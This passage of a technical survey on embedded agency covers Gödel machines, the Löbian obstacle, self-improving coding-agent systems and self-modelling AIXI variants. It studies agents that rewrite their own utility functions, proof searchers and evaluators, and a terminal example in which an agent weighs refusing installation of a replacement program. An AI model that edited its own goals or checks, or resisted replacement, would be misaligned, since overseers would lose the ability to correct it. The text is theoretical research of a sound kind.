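Wyeth and Hutter write that a theory in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau had answered a similar complaint in the 2013 interview, granting that the framework allows an agent to be a stone but saying that the real world does too. An advanced AI might copy itself and divide its work among many computers and robots, which would make it hard to say which system was the agent. Orseau told those who find the framework too difficult to blame the real world instead.

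This is an argument for the model's realism, but Wyeth and Hutter question whether the model is useful. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells never changes if nothing disturbs it. If the heart is such a block and no gliders ever reach it, the best possible agent is the block itself. The equation favors intelligent agents only if ρ describes a world where intelligence is needed, and Orseau and Ring say that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

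A universal mixture would not obviously solve this. AIXI's candidate environments all receive the same actions and return percepts in the same format. Space-time embedding has no shared format, so each environment can interpret the starting bits differently, and a program that works very well in one may be meaningless in another. The equation will probably favour a recognisable program only if ρ includes a good deal of knowledge about real computers. The definition is useful for stating what AI designers want, and for showing how much AIXI assumes by separating the agent from the world. So far, researchers have used it to prove few theorems about what the best agent would do.

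### Limited agents in an unlimited world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds assumptions to get more results. It notes that Orseau and Ring did not consider how an agent with limited capacity should learn. It requires the environment to be universal, meaning it can simulate any computation, and local, meaning the same rule updates every part of it from that part's immediate surroundings. The Game of Life satisfies both conditions. The agent is a finite machine inside the environment, with separate regions for its inputs, outputs and internal state.

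Locality restores the boundary between agent and environment that space-time embedding removed. If everything that affects the machine's internal state over a fixed number of steps passes through its input region, the machine is equivalent to an ordinary agent that exchanges actions and observations with a partially observable environment. But its capacity is always finite, so there is some behaviour it cannot produce, and no machine in such a world could run AIXI.

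Lewandowski and colleagues propose that such an agent should maximise its "interactivity", the difference between two Kolmogorov complexities:

I = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when given the past. If an agent's next 1,000 bits of behaviour are all 0s, for example, both terms are small, and so is the difference. If they are coin flips, both terms are about 1,000, and the difference is close to zero. If they repeat a random-looking passage from the agent's past, the first term is about 1,000 and the second is small, so interactivity is high. But the agent can repeat the passage only if it has stored it, which takes about 1,000 bits of memory. The paper proves in general that an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can reach.

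Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. Their practical measure compares the errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment with those of one that keeps learning. They prove that if an agent maximising this measure ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have. This follows almost directly from the definition, because once learning stops, the two predictors make the same errors and the score is zero. They also tested neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and did better with more layers, while the performance of networks with a standard nonlinear unit collapsed.

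The authors describe the link between interactivity and a general ability to adapt as speculative. Interactivity also gives the agent no reason to do anything useful or to protect its code. In a local environment, a glider that wrecks the machine enters through the input region like any other observation, and the wrecked machine becomes the agent's next internal state. The formalism treats both learning and damage as updates to that state, so whether an update is an improvement depends on a goal that someone has to supply separately.

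## The Gödel machine, an agent built to rewrite itself

A machine that is part of its world needs some way to tell whether a change to itself is an improvement or damage. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a strict standard, under which a machine may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. He named the machine after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formula of arithmetic can refer to itself.

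### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine is a computer with fixed hardware and a single lifetime of T steps. At each step the hardware performs one elementary operation, such as moving a pointer, while the environment keeps running. Unlike AIXI, a Gödel machine therefore uses up part of its lifetime whenever it calculates. Its usual goal is to maximise the expected sum of its rewards from the current step until step T.

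The software starts with a problem solver that interacts with the environment. This solver can be any learning algorithm, good or bad, including AIXItl.

The software also contains axioms, written in formal logic, that describe how the hardware changes the memory from one step to the next, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, what the designer knows about the environment, and how to calculate utility. For example, one axiom might state that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The axioms also describe all of the initial software, including the axioms themselves. They can do this without circularity because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

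The last part is a proof searcher, which runs alongside the problem solver. It tries out short programs that write proofs. Such a program can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what it reads in the machine's memory, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. It also writes a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a "switchprog". The searcher is looking for a proof of a target theorem of the form

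u(run the switchprog at time t₁) > u(carry on unchanged at time t₁)

where u is the expected utility. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and starting the rewrite take time too. If the proof arrives early enough, the machine waits for t₁ and hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite the problem solver, the axioms, the utility function and the proof searcher itself. Only a few variables that the hardware controls, such as the clock, are out of its reach.

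The initial searcher works in phases and gives shorter proof-writing programs more time. If a program's share of the time halves with every extra bit of length, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps in phase 10 and a 10-bit program runs for one. Each new phase doubles these times. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps to write its proof gets them in phase 30, by which time the whole search may have taken two billion steps. The search is therefore about two million times slower than the best program. Computer scientists who ignore constant factors would still call it optimal, because this factor depends on the length of the program and not on the difficulty of the task. Schmidhuber takes constant factors into account, and expects the machine to reduce this one by rewriting its searcher.

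### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that if the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, then running the switchprog now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

The proof compares switching now with carrying on unchanged. Carrying on keeps the searcher, so the utility of carrying on already includes every better rewrite that the searcher would go on to find. Switching has the higher utility only if the switchprog is better than all of those rewrites, after allowing for the delay in finding them.

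Suppose the machine earns 1 per step and has 100 steps left. Candidate A would earn 2 per step but would delete the searcher. If left alone, the searcher would find candidate B after 20 more steps, and B earns 3 per step. (Switching takes no time in this example.)

| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Install A, which deletes the searcher | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| Wait for B | 20 × 1 + 80 × 3 = 260 |
| Install a version of A that keeps the searcher, then B | 20 × 2 + 80 × 3 = 280 |

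A machine that accepted any immediate improvement would install the first version of A and lose 60. A Gödel machine with true axioms cannot prove the target theorem for that version, because the theorem is false. It might prove the theorem for the version that keeps the searcher. Every proof of a target theorem therefore also covers the later rewrites that the current rewrite makes possible or prevents.

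The theorem is "global" only in the narrow sense that it compares a rewrite with whatever this particular searcher would otherwise find, so the new program may still be far from the best possible one. The machine may also never prove a target theorem, in which case it keeps its initial problem solver for life and continues to use time on a fruitless search.

The axioms must be true as well as consistent. A description of a robot's motors can be free of contradictions and still be wrong, and the robot might then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

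The machine must also be able to prove that a rewrite is beneficial. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths, so even unlimited computing power would not let the machine use every improvement. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much with an improvement they can't prove useful either. But engineers often adopt changes because they worked in tests. A Gödel machine's axioms can include probability theory, so it could do something similar by proving that a rewrite has a higher expected utility given certain test results. Someone would first have to write axioms that determine how strongly such results count as evidence.

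The machine may replace its utility function only if the replacement is an improvement according to the present one. Like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, it also considers what its successor would do. It might still choose to make itself less intelligent. Schmidhuber notes that it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible.

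### Why the cost of computation creates a reason to rewrite

AIXI has nothing to gain from a rewrite partly because the theory doesn't count the time it spends computing. In Schmidhuber's lever example, that time does count. A machine earns a reward of 1 each time it presses a lever, and its initial problem solver is AIXItl. AIXItl cannot act until it has finished its setup, so a machine that runs for 10¹⁸ steps would stop long before then without having earned any reward.

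If the axioms describe the lever, there may be a short proof that it is better to abandon the setup and start pressing the lever. Even if the searcher takes a trillion steps to find this proof, the machine has 99.9999% of its lifetime left to press it. AIXItl on its own could not make this change because its setup routine is fixed.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years that spends the first 10 building itself a faster computer. If it receives no reward during those years, the new computer must raise its yearly reward by more than about 11% for its total over the remaining 90 years to exceed what it would have received in 100 years with the old one.

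Because computation takes time, a crude rewrite can also be better than a perfect one. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. It makes this one change to its plans and leaves the details for later. For this example he uses a weaker target theorem, which requires only that the change does not make things worse.

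Rewriting itself helps the machine find answers sooner but does not expand what it can compute. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the machine's program and proof searcher as changeable data in one larger computation. If every part of that computation is computable with some fixed set of resources, a single fixed program with the same resources can simulate the whole process, including the rewrites. A Gödel machine therefore also follows one policy throughout, if we count its hardware and initial software together as the program.

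### Comparison with AIXI and AIXItl

| | AIXI | AIXItl | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of computation | None | Limits on time and length, but no loss of reward for time used | Every operation takes a step of the machine's life |
| Can the search procedure change? | No | No | Yes, after a proof |
| Assumption about the environment | It belongs to the universal mixture | Same mixture | Whatever the axioms state |
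| What is optimal | Expected reward in the mixture | The rating, among programs with a suitable proof | Each rewrite, compared with continuing to search |

Schmidhuber counts the freedom to choose axioms as an advantage. The designer can assume that the environment is computable but unknown, that it follows a single known program, or that it is drawn from Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives little probability to environments that take a long time to compute. The designer can also choose a different kind of utility, such as worst-case reward.

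But if the designer chooses axioms that include a dogmatic prior like the one that misleads AIXI, the machine could correctly prove that a foolish rewrite has the highest expected utility.

The guarantees in the last row also cover different periods. AIXI has the best policy for its whole life, by its own prior, while a Gödel machine's guarantee covers only the moments when it rewrites itself. It may therefore perform badly before the first rewrite and for as long as it finds no proof. Unlike AIXI, however, a Gödel machine is something that someone could in principle build. Nobody had done so by 2006, when *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* noted that a practical version would probably require a careful choice of the initial axioms and proof searcher.

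### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A machine that acts on proofs has to judge what its future proofs will be worth. Fallenstein and Soares use a simpler agent to show how this leads to trouble. It has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", which may propose another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the agent finds the proof valid, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. Nobody needs to trust the suggester, because a suggestion without a valid proof has no effect.

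Now suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor of the same design, perhaps with a better suggester. Let T be the formal theory in which the agent checks proofs, and T′ the theory its successor will use. A human designer could defend the change as follows:

1. The successor will take either its own fallback action or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T′ proves is true.
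3. Therefore the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.
4. Switching to the new fallback is at least as good as taking the old one.
5. Therefore installing the successor is at least as good as taking the old fallback action.

The agent can verify step 1 by reading the successor's code, and Fallenstein and Soares take step 4 as given. Step 2 fails if the successor uses the same theory as the agent. T would then have to prove, for every statement φ,

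"if T proves φ, then φ is true"

Let φ be the statement 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, T would prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem implies that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves. The same theorem caused the earlier error of the agent choosing between $5 and $10. To trust its successor's choices in this way, the agent here would already have to prove that *every* action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst possible policy.

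An agent with a consistent theory therefore cannot use this argument to approve a successor that shares the theory, even if a human would find it obvious that the change is safe. More computing time does not help. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, a name they take from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

### Why the agent should not simply trust itself

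Adding an axiom that lets the agent trust its own theory makes the theory inconsistent. The procrastination paradox shows how the agent could then go wrong. Suppose the agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

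An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot trust its next version in this way, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox here, and any remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, is subject to almost the same paradox.

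### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way.

A more promising remedy uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which implies that the next is correct about a limited class of statements. These are claims that something holds at every step and that a computer can check one step at a time, such as "up to step n, the AI has not destroyed the world". Because the sequence is endless, the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. This seems to avoid the paradox because "the button will get pressed at some step" is a different kind of claim, which no finite number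 of checks can refute.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this remedy to agents that maximise discounted utility, as long as a computer can calculate the utility at each step. To prove that action a is at least as good as the fallback, the agent shows that, for every pair of cut-off times j and k, the utility from a up to j plus the most the agent could earn after j is at least the utility from the fallback up to k. Checking each pair takes only a finite calculation, so the claim belongs to the trusted class.

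Fallenstein and Soares found it difficult to apply these techniques to the Gödel machine. The machine compares changing itself with its fallback, which is to remain a Gödel machine, so the obstacle affects both options. By the argument above, it cannot approve another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the machine cannot rule out that it will one day find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy and adopt it by luck. They conclude that it cannot prove any action to be strictly better than staying as it is.

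That conclusion seems too sweeping for easy cases. If pressing the lever earns the maximum reward at every step, and continuing the setup earns nothing for at least one more step, then pressing is strictly better whatever the searcher might prove later. The obstacle arises when the comparison depends on the value of future proofs. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is beneficial. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good, and the machine cannot establish that in general.

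### Testing instead of proof

Before he turned to proof, Schmidhuber worked on machines that tested their own changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) dates his first concrete algorithms to his 1987 diploma thesis, written when computing was, by his estimate, about 100 million times more expensive. The thesis used genetic programming, which evolves programs through variation and selection, to evolve better methods of genetic programming. From 1994 he worked on policies that could edit themselves, with an algorithm that periodically undid any edits that had not led to a faster intake of reward. In 2003 he judged the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method only measured how useful past changes had been.

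Recent systems have returned to testing changes, which language models now write. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and Python code that supplies its tools and working methods. The agent studies its failures on programming tasks and edits its own code. The system tests each new version and archives it if it can still edit code, even if its score has dropped. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench version scored worse than their parents.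 When the original agent made all the edits, gains levelled off early.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that a version's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore pools the test results of each version's descendants to decide which version to modify next. They prove that perfect knowledge of a version's potential would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if proofs used no resources and tests were repeatable. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, because his machine has only one lifetime and every step of its search uses up part of it.

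*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its failures across tasks, or compare a failure with another lineage's attempt at the same task, before it edits itself. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the programs that judge the agents evolve along with the agents. A new judge takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known answers.

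| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley | 60 SWE-bench tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Mendel | 60 SWE-bench tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Red Queen | DeepSWE, tasks kept out of the search | 68.8% | 82.1% |

The systems use different language models, so the table shows each system's gain but does not rank them. The "before" figure for Red Queen is the score of GPT-6 Astra in a standard set-up with the same low reasoning effort. The same kind of search reached 75.0% with fixed evaluators.

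These machines avoid the Löbian obstacle because they never try to prove that a successor is trustworthy, but they also give up the Gödel machine's guarantee. Liu and colleagues warn that an edit may be wrong even when the evidence for it is good, and that a bad edit can persist in later descendants. Much also remains outside the machines' control. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the procedure that proposes changes editable, and the improved procedures worked even in a field where they had not evolved. But the language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to modify stayed fixed. The paper concludes that the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

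## Versions of AIXI that model themselves

To judge a change to its own code, an agent has to predict how it would act with and without the change. A Gödel machine attempts this with proofs. AIXI predicts with probabilities, but none of the hypotheses in its universal mixture describes AIXI. Since 2015, theorists have tried several ways to fix this.

### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

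AIXI's hypotheses, like the mixture ξ itself, are lower semicomputable, so programs can approximate them from below. AIXI's policy is not.

If a fixed rule breaks ties, then after each history AIXI takes one action with probability 1 and all others with probability 0. A program that approximates these probabilities from below starts each estimate at 0 and only raises it. The first action whose estimate rises must be the one AIXI takes, because the estimates for the others have to stay at 0. The program would therefore compute AIXI's policy, which no program can do. Leike and Hutter prove that the policy is not even limit computable.

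The class therefore also excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI and worlds in which part of the environment calculates what AIXI will do next. In such worlds, AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict the consequences of its own behaviour.

Giving the hypotheses more computing power is not enough to let a predictor model itself. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that a predictor needs more power than the environments it predicts. A predictor with a halting oracle could handle every ordinary program, but the oracle only answers questions about machines that don't have one, so the predictor would again be outside the class of environments it can predict.

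Adding the missing agent to the class by hand fails too, because adding player 2's policy to player 1's hypotheses changes player 1's best response. Player 2 then needs a new hypothesis about player 1, which changes player 2's best response, and so on. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A solution is a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who are uncertain which policy in the class they face.

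*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every policy in the class cooperates until a set step or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is also in the class. But adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property.

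### Oracles that answer at random

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. Each question names a machine M, an input and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. M may flip coins as well as consult the oracle. If M always outputs a 0 or a 1, the oracle follows three rules:

1. If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
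2. If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule prevents a paradox that would otherwise arise when a machine D checks whether D itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| Oracle's chance of answering yes | D's chance of outputting 1 | What the rules then require |
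|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always no |
| 70% | 30% | Always no |
| 50% | 50% | Any answer |
| 0% | 100% | Always yes |

Only the 50% row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin flip. If D's question used 0.8 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes 20% of the time.

Some machines can run forever without outputting anything. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle then answers as if the probability of a 1 were some number from 0.5 to 0.8, which divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs. Another machine can estimate this number by questioning the oracle and halving the range after each answer. Ten questions narrow it down to within a thousandth, without waiting for the original machine to stop.

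The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found one that is limit computable. Their algorithm takes the first k questions, considers only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, runs each machine for k steps, and discards any set of answers that already breaks the rules. As k grows, searching the remaining sets produces guesses that converge to a reflective oracle. Reflective oracles are not halting oracles, because their random answers remove too much information.

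### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI replaces AIXI's environments with machines that can consult a reflective oracle, and maximises expected reward as before. Its own policy is now such a machine too. Suppose it has to choose between actions L and R, with values V(L) and V(R) between 0 and 1. It can describe a machine that outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + (V(L) − V(R))/2

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If L is worth 0.6 and R is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is yes and the agent takes L. If the two are tied, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal. Ties make AIXI's choices hard to compute, but here they do no harm.

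The learning problem is now realizable even if the environment contains agents as powerful as this one. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of an environment that always outputs whichever bit the agent's predictor considers less likely, which could be done to any real predictor. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no hypothesis for this environment, but the reflective version does, and it correctly learns to give each bit a probability of 50%.

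The same thing happens in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Reflective agents learn to choose at random. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that such players come within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium in repeated games whose rules they know. If they don't know the rules, they may explore too little to learn them, even though the truth is among their hypotheses, but versions that use Thompson sampling still converge.

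Like AIXI, reflective AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every step, rather than predicting its own later actions. But it can consider more hypotheses about what might replace it. In the earlier terminal example, where the robot could install a new program, AIXI could only consider computable successors. Reflective AIXI can also consider the possibility that the new program is another reflective AIXI with a different goal.

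In exchange, reflective AIXI loses the ability to represent death as AIXI does, as an end to its percepts. The oracle distributes all the missing probability, so reflective AIXI has no hypothesis in which its percepts end. It can still expect an endless run of zero rewards.

The construction also assumes that all the agents consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players but sensible for an agent that uses the oracle to predict itself. Fallenstein and colleagues note that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real agents that predict each other will have to be uncertain about the results of calculations.

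### Self-AIXI

An agent can also learn what it will do by watching itself. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define Self-AIXI, which has two mixtures. The first, ξ, covers the environments it might be in, and the second, ζ, covers the policies it might be following. Percepts update ξ and the agent's own actions update ζ. After a history h, it takes the action a with the highest

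Q(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [r + γV(hae)]

where V is the value of continuing with the actions that ζ predicts. In AIXI's formula, V would be the best achievable value. Self-AIXI therefore improves on its predicted behaviour only in the present step. The improved action then becomes part of the history, so ζ gradually learns to predict the improvements, and later ones start from a higher base. Game-playing programs such as MuZero work similarly, by training a network to predict the moves that their search would select.

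In a test of practical approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap

V(best policy, ξ) − V(Self-AIXI, ξ)

shrinks to zero over time, whichever environment in the class is the true one. In the long run, Self-AIXI therefore does as well as AIXI by AIXI's own calculation. The proof makes two assumptions about Self-AIXI.

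One condition is that the agent's own policy belongs to the class that ζ covers. The 2023 paper left open which class would satisfy this. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies a machine can compute with a reflective oracle form such a class.

The other is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its predicted behaviour. On average, the shortfall after any single action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the actions the agent would actually take. With γ = 0.9, the first shortfall can be at most about 11% larger than the second.

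Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example where this fails. An agent that swims very well stands on an island and wants to reach another. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, and we ignore the time the swim takes, then jumping in is worth 1 to AIXI, because it plans to swim afterwards. Self-AIXI has never been in the water. If ζ gives only a 40% chance that it would swim rather than let itself sink, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out what it would have done. The shortfall is 0.6 in the water, 20% more than the 0.5 on land.

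Wyeth objects that the assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that the assumption holds except for some exotic classes of environments, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this. It builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors to show that, for some universal machine and some computable environment, an agent with a Solomonoff prior never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. The result holds for agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead. Self-AIXI therefore depends on the choice of universal machine, as AIXI does, and a bad choice can stop it from becoming as good as AIXI.

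An agent is sometimes right to distrust itself, however. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step in the corridor. In a radioactive room, it earns 1 per step if it works properly and 0 if it does not. It has misbehaved on seven of ten visits to the room. AIXI keeps going back because it plans to behave properly and so values the room at 1. An agent that predicts its own actions values the room at about 0.3 and stays in the corridor.

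AIXI's confidence in its own plans would help the swimmer but hurt the robot. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define, uses a single Solomonoff mixture for the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so each hypothesis must account for both actions and percepts. The agent's actions then count as evidence about its world. Joint AIXI still plans as AIXI does, taking the maximum over actions at every later step, so it doesn't use the mixture's predictions of its later actions.

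These actions result from a maximisation, so they come from outside the hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They use perhaps the simplest possible environment, where each percept is one bit that copies the latest action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the mixture never settles on this rule. The probability it gives to the correct percept falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so the product of these probabilities over all steps shrinks to zero.

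AIXI's own mixture cannot fail this way. It gives the copying environment some weight w, and this environment predicts every percept correctly, so the product never falls below w. AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input, whereas hypotheses in the joint mixture must also predict them. A program in the joint mixture that contains the copying rule can therefore lose weight when it assigns a low probability to an action that is taken.

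Solomonoff normalisation largely fixes the problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

Together, the two results show that the missing probability causes the fault in the copying example. Suppose at some step the mixture gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001. The other 0.399 belongs to hypotheses that predict no further percepts. Normalisation raises the 0.6 to about 0.998. So in the long run, the original mixture hardly ever assigns much probability to the wrong percept, but it keeps assigning substantial probability to the agent's death, if we interpret missing probability as death.

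It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The troublesome sequence of actions is uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose it. No one knows whether the normalised mixture learns environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

A reflective oracle removes the difficulty, because the agent's actions then come from inside the class. Wyeth combines such an oracle with a joint mixture and one-step planning. In this setting, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of separate mixtures differ by at most a constant factor, so Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own policy. According to a note added to the proof, it contains an error, and it is doubtful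 that the theorem is true as stated.

### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the joint approach furthest. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that produce both its actions and its percepts, and it uses both to update its beliefs about them. One version of the agent plans like AIXI. Others plan k steps ahead and use the mixture of universes to predict their own behaviour after that. As the mixture learns to predict this planning, the agent in effect looks further ahead, because the behaviour it predicts beyond its own k steps is itself planned k steps ahead.

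Because an action is evidence about the universe, it is also evidence about other agents in it. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let c be the probability that the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, and suppose any other opponent cooperates with probability 1/2.

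| Choice | Opponent is a copy | Opponent is not a copy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 1 + c |
| Defect | 1 | 2 | 2 − c |

The agent cooperates if c is more than 1/2. AIXI would treat the opponent's choice as independent of its own, so defecting would always gain 1. The paper's agent follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice.

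The paper argues that the simplicity prior supports such reasoning. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, specifying two copies of it in a universe takes little more than 1,000 bits, because the same code can be run twice, while specifying two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. The paper proves that, for any universal machine, a Solomonoff prior over universes makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

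The agent can be right about its universe only if its class includes universes that contain agents like itself. The paper constructs such a class in two ways, one that extends earlier work on reflective oracles and one that uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. The mixture averages over machines that can consult this oracle, so the mixture and the oracle are defined in terms of each other. The paper proves that a consistent pair exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives each machine some weight.

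| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of its answers | Any machine that can consult it | The mixture's next prediction |
| Missing probability | Divided between the possible outputs | Left out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Can have an infinite horizon | Approximate, over finitely many steps |

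With the new oracle, missing probability can again represent an end, here that of the whole universe, including the agent. But this requires limiting how often a machine may consult the oracle before each output. Agents that use the inductor therefore have to approximate, with a planning horizon that grows and errors that shrink over time.

With either oracle, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, including their predictions of themselves and of each other. Groups of these agents approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its beliefs about how its choices relate to the others' choices. These beliefs may be wrong about actions that no agent takes, so the equilibrium allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

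### How a rewrite appears to each agent

Agents that plan every later action and agents that predict some of their later actions can both foresee a new program, but they represent it differently.

| Agent | Assumption about its later actions | How it can represent a new program |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | It will choose the best ones | The environment stops responding to its actions |
| Reflective AIXI | It will choose the best ones | The same, but the new program can be as powerful as the agent |
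| Self-AIXI | They will follow the policies that fit its past actions | Its own actions change after the installation |
| Joint AIXI | It will choose the best ones | The mixture can predict changed actions, but the plan ignores this |
| Agents with a mixture over universes | Depends on the version | One program describes the changes in both actions and percepts |

Put Self-AIXI in the terminal example, with ten steps left and rewards of 1 for installing the program, 0.5 for each L and nothing for R. Suppose that it expects to keep taking L if it refuses. If it believes that it would always take R after installing the program with probability q, and L otherwise, installing is worth

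1 + 9 × 0.5 × (1 − q)

and refusing is worth 5. It refuses if q is above about 11%. AIXI's threshold was the same, but there the 11% was a belief about the environment, whereas here it is a belief about the agent's own behaviour. Neither agent can safely get direct evidence before it decides.

The theorems about prediction still apply after the agent's program is actually rewritten. A universe that replaces the program at step 100, for example, is in the class as long as a machine with the right oracle can produce it. The theorems about good choices no longer apply, because they assume that the same rule selects every action.

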